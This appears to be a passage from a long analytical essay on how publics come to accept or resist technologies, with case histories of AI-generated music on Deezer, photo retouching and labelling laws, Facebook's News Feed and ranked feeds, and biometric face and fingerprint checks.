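AI-generated music goes further than pitch correction, since there may be no singer at all. The French streaming service Deezer has tracked it with a detection tool since January 2025 and labeled it for listeners since June 2025. In August 2025, Deezer was receiving nearly 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 20% of uploads, according to Michigan Public (2025). Deezer (2025) put the figure at 50,000 a day, or 34%, that November. By summer 2026 it was nearly 90,000 a day, and AI-generated tracks made up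 more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

This music makes up a much smaller share of listening than of uploads. It accounts for 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer classed 85% of those streams in 2025 as fraudulent, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). Fraudsters typically use software to play tracks repeatedly and collect royalties. If that 85% still holds, genuine listening to AI music makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, had wondered whether young people would switch to AI music. By August 2025 he had seen no sign of it, and he thought much of the material was essentially spam.

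Deezer leaves detected AI tracks out of its recommendations, so its users seldom come across them, and these figures therefore don't prove that listeners reject AI music. Deezer (2026) reports that 97% of listeners could not tell AI-generated from human-made music in a blind test, and that 43% of people moving to Deezer from other services already had AI tracks in their playlists, many presumably without knowing it.

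In the same survey, an October 2025 Ipsos poll of 9,000 adults in eight countries, 80% wanted clear labels on AI-generated music. People can want a label without objecting to what it describes, just as they like to know the ingredients of food they are happy to eat. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it has made labels a selling point.

Pew has asked Americans how they react to AI in songs and other works, but experiments can test the reaction directly. In *AI Composer Bias*, Shank, Stefanik and colleagues (2023) first played people electronic and classical excerpts and asked them to guess the composer. People gave lower ratings to music they believed was by an AI, but they may have guessed AI because they already disliked the music. The next two experiments therefore told participants who the composer was. This made no difference to ratings of electronic music,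 but people who thought an AI had written a classical excerpt liked the same kind of music less than people who didn't.

Information about the composer therefore matters in some genres and not in others, perhaps because people already expect machines in electronic music and judge it from a different reference point. That would fit the history of Auto-Tune in trap. But listeners to electronic music may just care less about who composed a piece. The experiment didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show that familiarity with machines caused the difference.

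Better evidence may come from a switch that Deezer promised for the end of 2026, which will let users exclude fully AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from their searches. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) announced the switch when Deezer had detected more than 42 million such tracks. The share of users who turn it on would show how many mind enough to act, but it would undercount objectors, because many people never change default settings and those who rarely encounter AI music on Deezer have little reason to.

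### Retouched portraits, magazine covers and phones

Disputes over retouching are nearly as old as photography. In *On Photography*, Susan Sontag (1977) writes that a German photographer astonished crowds at the 1855 Paris exposition by showing retouched and unretouched versions of the same portrait. She says that people became keener to have their pictures taken once they learned that photographs could be falsified. Also in 1855, Eugène Durieu and Paul Périer, both members of the French Photographic Society, argued over the practice. Durieu thought that a photographer who used a brush had abandoned photography. Périer saw no reason to refuse a tool that improved the picture. In 1889, the British photographer Peter Henry Emerson still complained in *Naturalistic Photography* that retouching turned any photograph, good or bad, into a bad drawing.

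By then retouching was an ordinary service of portrait studios. Its critics were mostly photographers, while its customers were sitters who paid for it because they wanted to look better. A magazine reader, by contrast, does not ask for an alteration and may not know about it.

Several later scandals were about that difference. In 2003 the actor Kate Winslet objected that the British edition of *GQ* had made her look thinner without asking her. In 2007 the website Jezebel published the original photo from a *Redbook* cover of the singer Faith Hill beside the retouched version. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority banned two L'Oréal advertisements in 2011, one with Julia Roberts and one with Christy Turlington, because the company couldn't show that the pictures gave an honest impression of what its make-up did. The next year Julia Bluhm, a 14-year-old from Maine, gathered more than 80,000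 signatures asking *Seventeen* for unaltered pictures of girls, and the magazine promised not to change their faces or body shapes. If readers complained less about *Seventeen* after that, it may have been because the magazine had dealt with the complaint.

Meanwhile, people began editing their own pictures. The app Facetune let phone owners smooth skin and reshape faces from 2013, and Snapchat introduced animated "lenses" in 2015. In 2023 Adobe and Google released tools that use generative AI to add, move or remove parts of a photograph. *National Geographic* had caused a scandal in 1982 by moving two pyramids closer together to fit its cover. Phone users can now make a similar change to a holiday picture in seconds, and few people would remark on it.

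People who edit their own photos choose the alterations, as sitters did in nineteenth-century studios. That could explain much of the easy acceptance of self-editing without habituation. But the edited pictures still affect everyone else who sees them. In 2023 there was fresh alarm over Bold Glamour, a TikTok filter that stayed convincingly in place on a moving face, and the company later announced limits on some appearance-changing effects for users under 18. A habituated response should revive when a thing looks different, as it did with the changing security warnings, and this may be an example. But the filter also gave people a new reason to worry, because viewers could no longer spot it by watching for glitches.

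### Labels for retouched bodies

France and Norway responded to the effect on viewers by requiring labels. Since October 2017, French advertisers have had to print "retouched photograph" on commercial pictures of models whose bodies they have digitally made thinner or heavier. The fine can reach 37,500 euros, or 30% of the cost of the advertisement if that is more. The rule doesn't cover changes to skin or hair. Norway's broader law, in force since July 2022, prescribes a standard label for any advertisement in which a person's body shape, size or skin has been altered, including paid posts by influencers who have used a filter.

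The theory behind the labels is that people feel worse about their own bodies because they compare them with the bodies in the pictures. If they know that software has altered a body, they should stop treating it as a fair comparison.

An early experiment supported this. Slater, Tiggemann and colleagues (2012) found in *Reality Check* that young women who saw fashion pictures with warning labels were less dissatisfied with their bodies afterwards than women who saw the same pictures unlabelled. But Tiggemann, Slater and colleagues (2013) found no such benefit in *Disclaimer Labels on Fashion Magazine Advertisements*, and labels that named the altered body part increased dissatisfaction among women who habitually compared their looks with other people's. The likely reason is that such labels draw attention to the body part they name, as Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2014) found when they tracked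 women's eye movements in *Directing Gaze*. *Labels to Prevent the Detrimental Effects of Media on Body Image* (Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers, 2020) combined the available experiments and found no good evidence that labels protect people.

The theory seems to fail at its last step, because people can know that a picture is unreal and still wish they looked like the person in it. This is a serious problem for labels as a health measure, though most of the experiments showed pictures to young women for a few minutes and didn't test the effects of years of compulsory labels.

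The laws could also discourage advertisers from retouching bodies, since a company can avoid the label by using unretouched ones. The picture agency Getty Images stopped accepting commercial photographs with retouched body shapes on the day the French rule took effect. A regulator could measure this effect by counting retouched bodies in advertising before and after the law, which would be more informative than asking people whether they still mind retouching.

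Another argument for labels is that people are entitled to know, whether or not the labels have any health benefit. The 80% who want labels on AI music may feel this way. By that standard, a label succeeds if people notice and understand it, even if they enjoy the song or envy the model just as much.

### News photographs

On March 10, 2024, Kensington Palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her three children. The Associated Press, Reuters, Agence France-Presse and Getty Images distributed it, then withdrew it within hours after editors noticed inconsistencies, including a misaligned sleeve on Princess Charlotte's cardigan. The Princess apologized the next day, saying that, like many amateur photographers, she occasionally experimented with editing. A senior Agence France-Presse editor said the agency no longer regarded the palace as a trusted source.

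AP prohibits photo edits that would be unremarkable in a family album. Its photographers may crop a picture and make small adjustments to its tone, but they may not add or remove anything, even red eye from a flash. In 2014 AP cut ties with Narciso Contreras, who had shared a Pulitzer Prize for pictures of the war in Syria, because he had erased a colleague's video camera from the corner of one frame. The edit did not change what the picture showed about the war. In 2023 AP applied the same principle to generative AI, which its staff may not use to add or remove elements of a photograph.

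Decades of ordinary retouching haven't worn away the norm against altering news photographs. The most obvious reason is that a news photograph serves as evidence. People edit holiday pictures to make them look good, but newspaper readers want to know what was in front of the camera. If even a small alteration goes unpunished, they have grounds to doubt the rest.

The form of the rule probably helps as well. Its standard is the original scene rather than the usual amount of editing, so it does not drift as editing becomes more common. Schneier and Raghavan want a similar standard for privacy, one fixed by argument rather than current habits. News agencies have an advantage over privacy regulators because an original photograph usually exists and an editor can ask to see it.

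Still, the withdrawal is direct evidence only of how editors reacted, not the public. The picture drew wide interest partly because the Princess had been out of sight since an operation in January and rumors about her health were circulating. An altered portrait of a less closely watched family might have passed through the agencies unnoticed, and there is no way to count the ones that did.

### What case histories leave open

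Histories like these are most useful for establishing the order of events, which is sometimes enough to rule out an explanation. For example, fear of the unfamiliar can't account for protests that began a decade after "Believe". Histories can also show that a norm has changed in a particular trade. An engineer's feeling that they can't release an untuned vocal is good evidence of this, as is a news agency's rulebook.

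The case histories are much weaker on causes. Complaints about Auto-Tune may have declined because listeners got used to it, because performers used it better, because engineers switched to less noticeable tools, or because teenagers who had grown up with T-Pain replaced older record buyers. All of these happened at about the same time. To separate their effects, researchers would have needed to play the same tuned and untuned recordings to listeners of different ages every few years from 1998 onward, and there seems to be no such study. *«So sa-a-a-ad that you’re leaving»*, a history of music made with Auto-Tune, notes that musicologists have written little about its impact, even though everyone agrees it had one.

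The stories also don't show how many people objected. The surviving evidence comes from a famous rapper, a band on a red carpet and photographers with a professional reason to care, all of whom reporters or editors chose to quote. Their objections may have been common among the public or very rare. The 1.5 million sales of "Believe" don't show whether the millions of people who didn't buy it objected, either.

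## Case history: algorithmic feeds

There is better evidence about social media feeds than about Auto-Tune. Researchers surveyed Facebook users a month after the first mass protest against a feed, and others have since run experiments that change what people see in their feeds.

### The News Feed revolt of 2006

Until September 5, 2006, Facebook users who wanted to know what a friend was doing had to open the friend's profile page. That day Facebook launched News Feed, which listed changes to all their friends' profiles, such as the end of a relationship, on the home page. It also launched Mini-Feed, which listed each person's recent activity on their own profile. Facebook didn't change who had permission to see anything. The first News Feed probably didn't rank posts by predicted interest. Facebook called it personalized, but according to Silicon Republic's *How old do you feel now that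 Facebook’s News Feed is 10* (2016), stories originally appeared in the order they were posted.

A student at Northwestern University started a group called Students Against Facebook News Feed. Within 72 hours it had more than 745,000 members, as Time reported that week. Ruchi Sanghvi, who worked on the feed, recalled ten years later that almost 10% of users had threatened to leave or boycott the site, according to Quartz's *Facebook can thank haters for the success of its news feed*. The feed helped the protest spread because people learned about the protest groups through it.

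Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, first told users to calm down and pointed out that the feeds showed nobody anything they couldn't already see. But on Friday he wrote, "We really messed this one up," and Facebook (2006) announced settings that let people keep particular actions out of the feeds, including wall posts, comments on photos, new friendships and the removal of a relationship status. The same information stayed on people's profiles, as Internet News' *Facebook Fixes Feed Problem* pointed out, so friends could still look it up.

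According to International Business Times, the organizers said Facebook's settings dealt with most of their basic complaints, and the protest soon subsided. Three days is too short for habituation to explain much of the decline.

Page views, which had been flat all year, then rose by more than 40% in a month, according to figures from the web-measurement company Alexa in Adweek's *Facebook numbers booming since Feeds launch*. Part of the increase may be seasonal, since American students return to college around September. The number of separate visitors fell between August and September, so the growth came from people looking at more pages each. Later growth is even harder to attribute to the feed, because Facebook (2006) announced on September 26 that anyone with a valid email address could now join. The number of visitors doubled in the months that followed, according to Digital Trends'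 *Facebook Growth Explodes*. None of these figures shows whether the people who had protested now approved of the feed.

### Why people felt exposed

In *Privacy as information access and illusory control*, Hoadley, Xu and colleagues (2010) investigated why a feature that released no new information had made people so angry. A month after the launch, they sent a survey to 1,000 randomly selected members of a large American university. Of the 290 who replied, 172 used Facebook.

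Among those users, 68% remembered reacting negatively when they first found out about the feed, and 29% very negatively. While 49% were still uncomfortable with the information it provided, only 6% were very uncomfortable. Their outrage may have faded, but the questions were worded differently, the first relied on memory, and Facebook had added the new settings in between.

Two-thirds of users agreed that the same information had been available before and had become easier to get. Hoadley and colleagues attribute the anger to the change from "pull" to "push". When friends had to come and look, people felt that they controlled who knew what. They lost that feeling once the site delivered every change to all their friends, even though the permissions were the same. Hoadley and colleagues therefore call the loss of control "illusory".

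That word seems misleading. Suppose a student has 200 friends, each with a 2% chance of opening the student's profile on the day after a breakup. About four people will find out. If the feed shows the news to half the friends, 100 will. The student has lost something real, the likelihood that hardly anyone would notice. Hoadley and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that users worry more about what others are likely to see than about what others could see. In *Facebook's Privacy Trainwreck*, the social media researcher danah boyd (2008) likewise attributed the distress to a sense of exposure and invasion, because information that had taken effort to find was now in plain view.

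None of the respondents had closed an account, but 56% said they had become less willing to reveal information about themselves, and 49% had changed their privacy settings. Anyone who counted only closed accounts would have concluded that the feed had not damaged trust.

Users' own accounts count somewhat against the idea that the anger was a panic spread by the press and the activists' petition. Most users (80%) denied that they had protested because others did, and those who thought the petition had influenced them were no less comfortable with the feed than the rest. However, people are not always good judges of what has influenced them.

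Hoadley and colleagues also observed that many users came to enjoy the feed once it had controls, and that some kept changing their profiles to get their friends' attention. They gave no figures. If it was common, users had found a purpose for the feed, much as rappers did for Auto-Tune.

### Filters that users did not notice

Facebook later began to select and order posts by predicting what would interest each user. In *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015), Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 did not know software was filtering their feeds. Some had noticed that a friend's posts were missing and concluded that the friend was avoiding them.

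The researchers then showed participants all their friends' posts next to the ones the feed had displayed. Many were surprised or angry at first, especially when the feed had left out posts from close friends or relatives.

Until that moment, the 25, like listeners to hidden pitch correction, had had no chance to accept or reject the filter. A pollster who asked whether they were happy with their feeds might still have recorded satisfaction and taken it as support for the filter.

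The follow-up is better evidence of acceptance. When the researchers contacted participants again two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with their feeds as they had been before they learned about the filtering, and they felt more in control. The group was small, and the researchers had taken each participant through their own feed in detail, so other users might react differently to a headline about secret filtering.

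In June 2014, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For a week in January 2012, the experiment hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some posts containing negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words, and the same pattern held for negative posts and words. The largest difference was about one word in a thousand.

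The reaction was furious, mostly because Facebook had tried to alter people's moods without asking them. Kramer apologized, and the journal that had published the experiment added an editorial expression of concern about consent. The effect was too small to explain the anger, and Facebook had for years been deciding which posts people saw. Many people were familiar with the feed but evidently unprepared to learn that the company had this power and would use it for its own purposes.

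Many users objected when Twitter and Instagram switched from chronological to ranked feeds in 2016. The hashtag #RIPTwitter spread that February after a press report about Twitter's plans, and hundreds of thousands of people signed a petition against Instagram's change. Both companies went ahead, but Twitter brought back an easy option to see posts in chronological order in 2018, and Instagram did the same in 2022. Some users evidently still wanted a chronological feed, and the companies apparently thought there were enough of them to be worth serving.

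### Experiments with chronological feeds

Many researchers have tested ranked feeds by switching people to chronological ones. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to do this for three months around the 2020 American election. Users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarization, political knowledge and other main attitudes did not change significantly.

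The drop in time spent seems to last. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds in long-running tests. Those users spent less time on the platforms and were less likely to keep coming back, and the difference persisted for months or years. If people used ranked feeds more only because they were accustomed to them, the difference should have shrunk as they got used to the alternative. So ranking does hold people's attention, though the platforms' "chronological" feeds usually included some quality filters.

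The finding that attitudes stay the same is less secure. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) points out that switching an algorithm off may reveal little about what it did when it was first switched on. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. X let all users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed at the time, so the researchers could test the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

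Among people who started on the chronological feed, 82% of those moved to the algorithmic one used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Those who were moved also shifted in a conservative direction on several current issues. For example, 41% held an unfavorable view of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

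The likely reason is that the algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those accounts. The accounts a person follows also fill the chronological feed. After seven weeks of the algorithm, participants' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than they would have otherwise. Someone who returns to the chronological feed therefore doesn't get the old feed back. The baseline has literally shifted, which also affects the research, because a chronological feed in 2020 or 2023 could already have been shaped by years of ranking.

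Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and people who seek one out may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The results also cover only one platform in one summer. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to treat the null result on Facebook as proof that ranking has no political effect.

Other researchers have compared different kinds of ranking. In a 2025 experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, a browser extension moved hostile partisan posts up or down people's X feeds for ten days, which changed their warmth toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several less divisive rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. These rankings reduced polarization, while daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit and rose by 19 on X. A feed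 can apparently be less divisive without losing much of its audience. The researchers could only test this in desktop browsers, however, because they couldn't alter the phone apps.

There is much less evidence on whether people are more satisfied with one feed than another. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing, though questions about life satisfaction are an imprecise way to judge a feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) more directly asked Twitter users about particular tweets, then re-ranked the tweets by their answers. The resulting feed contained less anger and partisanship than the one Twitter had built to attract clicks and replies, so what people say they want to see evidently differs from what holds their attention.

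### Staying with a default

Before the X experiment, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. These shares are not a reliable measure of preference, because the algorithmic feed was the default. To choose the chronological feed, people had to know it existed, understand the difference, and make some effort to switch.

The experiment suggests that staying with a default feed is weak evidence of approval, since most participants stayed with whichever feed they were assigned. About 85% said they had kept to it most or all of the time, and those who had to change feeds were only slightly more likely to drop out than those who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%). Payment no doubt helped to keep them there, but habit and inertia can have the same effect outside an experiment.

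Companies can also make algorithmic feeds harder to leave. Facebook at one point hid the setting that returned users to "Most Recent", according to a column reposted in Hot Air's *Social-media algorithms rule how we see the world* (2021).

Even people who deliberately stay on a platform may not approve of it. In a 2023 study, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using them. On average, they wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, but would have paid $28 and $10 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give up the apps. They used the apps partly because everybody else did. Other people may stay out of resignation.

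### Lawsuits and laws of 2025 and 2026

By 2026, feeds faced a different objection, that companies had designed them to be addictive and that this harmed children. On March 25, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube to blame for the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used social media compulsively since early childhood. Meta was to pay 70% of the $6 million award (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July Meta appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

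In the same week as the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing information about child sexual exploitation (Euronews, 2026). The New Mexico judge later ordered Meta to pay $942 million and to change how its products work for young users, according to KQED.

School districts have sued as well. In May, a rural Kentucky district settled the first of about 1,200 such cases to approach trial, according to Fortune (2026). The companies agreed to pay $27 million, as Bloomberg's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026) reports.

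The largest case, brought by dozens of states against Meta, went to trial in Oakland in August 2026. Within weeks, the two sides announced a settlement worth up to $17 billion. Meta denied liability but agreed to change teenagers' accounts, adding features such as time limits, according to PBS. Daily Journal reported that Meta will pay $1.2 billion a year for ten years, plus up to $500 million a year if other major platforms adopt similar changes, so only $12 billion is guaranteed. The judge said she was inclined to approve the deal.

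According to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026), one of the states' accusations was that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had publicly promoted "Take a Break", a feature that nudged young people to close the app, although very few teenagers used it. When a safeguard is off by default and hardly anybody turns it on, it can look reassuring while protecting very few people.

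These cases are poor measures of public concern. Platforms had long defeated lawsuits by arguing that they weren't responsible for what users posted, so lawyers turned to design, where they had a better chance. A verdict about one woman also can't establish how much feeds harm young people in general, and a settlement without an admission of liability proves even less. But the cases show that feeds were still controversial after people had lived with them for two decades.

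Legislators have tried to restrict algorithmic ranking. A 2024 California law bars platforms from using minors' personal data to select the posts in their feeds, unless a parent consents, and a federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025. New York passed a similar law in 2024. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and personalized recommendations, broke the EU's Digital Services Act.

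That act also gives users of the largest platforms a right to at least one version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling (the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like). In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled that Meta had undermined this right, because Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed after they had chosen the other one. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to keep users on the feed they chose. Without such a rule, the number of people on the profiled feed would partly reflect how often the app had returned them to it.

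### What the first protesters saw and missed

The people who protested against Facebook's feed in 2006 objected to exposure, such as having all their acquaintances hear about a breakup at once. The later lawsuits are about compulsive use and children. A regulator guided by the protest would have asked for controls over what friends could see, which Facebook supplied within three days, and would have had little reason to ask how long people spent on the site.

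The protesters could hardly have predicted today's criticisms, because the feed of 2006 lacked many of the features that critics now blame. Facebook added the Like button in 2009, and ranking, endless video and constant phone notifications also came later. Each change was smaller than the original jump from profile pages to a feed, a pattern that Hartzog and colleagues would expect to produce less protest. The early critic who came closest was probably boyd, who asked in 2006 whether such invasions might weaken meaningful social ties and whether people could cope with so much information about one another, according to Joho the Blog's *danah on Facebook and privacy* (2006). Those questions concerned friendship and attention, and did not amount to a forecast of addiction among children.

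One complaint behind both the first protest and the later laws was that a company had changed what people saw without offering a way to refuse. Facebook addressed this for the items in the first feed but treated it as a problem with one feature. Its staff had discussed shutting News Feed down, but they could see that activity had doubled, and Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook executive, later said that the huge protest group had ironically helped prove the feed was working. The states that sued Meta alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to hold children "for longer and longer periods of time" (California Attorney General, *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win*, 2026). If they are right, the rise in activity that reassured Facebook in 2006 may have been an early sign of the problem they describe.

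## Case history: face and fingerprint checks

People now use face and fingerprint checks to unlock phones, board planes and join online chats, and police use them to decide whom to stop on shopping streets. People adopted some of these checks within months and have protested against others for 25 years, although all of them use much the same technology. British pollsters have repeated several of their questions, which provides some evidence of how opinion changed as use grew.

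### Verification, identification and age estimation

A phone that unlocks by face carries out verification, which engineers call "one-to-one" matching, by comparing the face in front of it with one stored template (a numerical description of the owner's face). A police camera carries out identification, or "one-to-many" matching, by comparing every passing face with a watchlist of many people. Age estimation software estimates a person's age from a picture, without matching the face to a stored one or identifying the person.

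Identification is more prone to false alarms. Apple says the chance that a random stranger could unlock someone's phone with Face ID is less than one in a million. If a street camera had an error rate of one in a million for each comparison and checked each face against a watchlist of 10,000 people, it would falsely match about 1% of passers-by. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, so such a camera system would have raised about 35,000 false alarms. The Met's real system raises far fewer, partly because the police set it to require a very close match, which also makes it miss more wanted people.

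The social differences probably matter more. A phone's owner chooses to enroll, gets the benefit, and can use a passcode instead. Someone walking past a police camera hasn't enrolled, may not notice it, and can refuse only by taking another route. A person who unlocks a phone by face every day could therefore still object to the police camera for the same reasons they had before they used face unlock.

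Researchers for the ICO found that people were most comfortable with familiar identity checks, such as those on phones and at airports. Many linked their comfort to everyday uses such as online banking. Habituation might explain this, but people also mostly choose these checks and benefit from them.

### From the Super Bowl to the iPhone

In January 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, filmed football fans as they entered the Super Bowl and compared their faces with a file of known criminals. Most fans found out afterwards. The software flagged 19 people, the police arrested nobody, and critics renamed the event the "Snooper Bowl". Tampa's police then tried face recognition in a nightlife district and gave up in 2003 without having caught anyone. The London borough of Newham started a similar scheme in 1998. It had made no matches after four years, according to The Lead's *Facial recognition technology*,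 and it ended soon afterwards.

Protest against these early schemes faded because the schemes ended, and they ended mainly because they didn't work. The public had little chance to get used to them.

Apple added a fingerprint reader to the iPhone in 2013 and face unlocking in 2017. Both caused some alarm. Senator Al Franken pointed out in 2013 that people can change a stolen password but not a stolen fingerprint, and German hackers fooled the reader within days of its release. The worries soon faded. Apple said in 2016 that 89% of customers with the reader used it. Apple has an interest in reporting a high figure, but hardly anyone doubts that most owners use these features.

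Phones are probably the best case for ITIF's view that fears fade when people find them groundless. Some people feared that Apple would build a central database of fingerprints, but Apple designed the phone to keep the fingerprint template on the device. Owners also found that they no longer had to type a code dozens of times a day. Habituation may have played some part, but it isn't needed to explain such a quick change.

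### American bans and their loosening

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own police and other departments from using face recognition. Oakland, Boston and others followed, and Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses. San Francisco soon had to amend its law because the original wording also covered city employees' iPhones, and its legislators evidently didn't object to using face recognition to unlock a phone.

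Some places later relaxed their limits on police use of face recognition. New Orleans banned it in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. Virginia restricted it in 2021 and loosened the rules a year later, and California let a three-year ban on its use in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023. Familiarity probably wasn't the reason, because a ban gives residents less chance to get used to the technology. Supporters of loosening the rules mostly pointed to the rise in violent crime after 2020.

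Pew asked Americans different questions about police use of face recognition in 2019 and 2021, so its surveys can't show whether national opinion changed. In June 2019, 56% of about 4,300 adults trusted law enforcement agencies to use the technology responsibly. In November 2021, 46% of about 10,300 thought widespread police use would be good for society, 27% thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. People can trust the police with face recognition and still not want it used widely.

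The 2019 survey is more informative about trust in different operators. Only 36% of respondents trusted technology companies to use face recognition responsibly, and 18% trusted advertisers. The same people answered all three questions, so general familiarity with the technology can't explain the gaps.

### Airports and low refusal rates

At American airport security, an officer's machine usually verifies a traveler's identity by comparing their face with the photo on their identity document. Boarding gates for international flights often use small-scale identification, comparing each face with photos of everyone booked on the flight. Travelers can generally ask for a manual check instead, but the border agency's rules give foreigners less choice than citizens.

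Delta Air Lines said in 2019 that fewer than 2% of passengers at its Atlanta international terminal opted out of face checks, and that 72% of customers preferred them to ordinary boarding. Delta was promoting the system, and the 72% is hard to interpret without knowing who was surveyed and what they were asked. The opt-out rate records what passengers did, but it is also hard to interpret.

Refusing, like leaving a default feed, takes knowledge and effort as well as an objection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of passengers object, 40% of those know they can refuse, and 15% of those are willing to hold up a queue. The refusal rate is then 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.018, or 1.8%. A rate as low as Delta's could therefore occur even if nearly a third of passengers objected.

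A lack of information made it harder for travelers to refuse face checks. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the border agency's notices about the checks were sometimes missing, incomplete or out of date. Some travelers may also worry that refusing will look suspicious or make them miss a flight.

A low refusal rate is better evidence of acceptance when refusing is easy. An airport could ask every passenger which check they preferred and keep the two queues equally short. If only 2% still chose the manual check, the airport could reasonably conclude that few people mind the biometric one. It could also vary the signs and waiting times between gates. If more passengers refused where refusing was easier, the refusal rate at the other gates would understate how many people object.

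### Police cameras in Britain

The only way to opt out of a face check on a British street is to avoid the street. The Met says people are free to avoid its cameras, but in 2019 officers in east London stopped a man who had covered his face as he passed the cameras, and fined him £90 for disorderly behavior after an argument.

Early police trials of live face recognition went badly. Police scanned fans at the Download music festival in 2015, and the Met tried the technology at the Notting Hill Carnival a year later. The Lead notes that 92% of the face matches at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff were wrong. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over where to use it and whom to look for.

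Use has since grown quickly. According to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026), the Met has used the technology operationally since 2020, and by May 2026 credited it with helping to arrest about 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests in a six-month pilot. The Met planned permanent cameras on Oxford Street for December 2026 (Crow's Nest, *Met Police deploys live facial recognition*, 2026), and Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first operation in Bath in late November.

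The technology has also improved. In the year to September 2025, the Met's cameras produced 2,077 alerts (Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*) and falsely identified ten people, eight of them black (BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*), an error in about 0.5% of alerts. People who objected in 2017 because the matches were usually wrong now have a good reason to object less, although the race of those ten people leaves a concern about bias. Greater accuracy doesn't address the objection to police scanning people they don't suspect of anything.

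Two surveys suggest that familiarity did not steadily increase support for police face recognition as the cameras spread. The psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray put the same questions to 1,107 people across the United Kingdom in 2020 and 1,001 in England and Wales in January 2026, as they describe in an article republished by the University of Reading. The share comfortable with police searching for people on watchlists barely rose, from 79% to almost 80%, and the share who trusted the police to use face recognition responsibly fell from 63% to about 55%. The slight difference in the areas surveyed could explain a small part of that fall, but probably not all eight points.

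London has the largest survey series. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) interviews more than 19,000 residents a year. In late 2022, 80% supported live face recognition to identify serious criminals. Support was 84% in the year to June 2025 and 77% in the year to June 2026, according to MOPAC's *Public Voice Performance Overview*. MOPAC now does all its interviews face to face, but in 2022 it was still switching back from telephone interviews, so that year's figure isn't fully comparable. The recent seven-point fall is much too large to be sampling error.

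All these levels are probably somewhat too high. In MOPAC's *Public Attitude Survey (PAS) Q4 2025-26*, interviewers first read out a statement that the technology "helps to prevent and detect crime" and that the system immediately deletes images of people it doesn't match, without mentioning errors or objections. But the statement could hardly have caused the fall unless MOPAC changed it between the two years.

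One possible cause is declining trust in the Met, which fell from 74% to 70% over the same period. Trust dropped sharply after a BBC documentary in October 2025 about officers at Charing Cross police station. In the 2022 data, people who distrusted the Met were about 25 points less likely to support face recognition. At that rate, a four-point fall in trust would reduce support by only about one point (0.04 × 25). Some people who still trusted the Met may also have become warier of its cameras, but most of the fall in support remains unexplained. It may have come from direct experience, news coverage or dislike of how fast the cameras were spreading.

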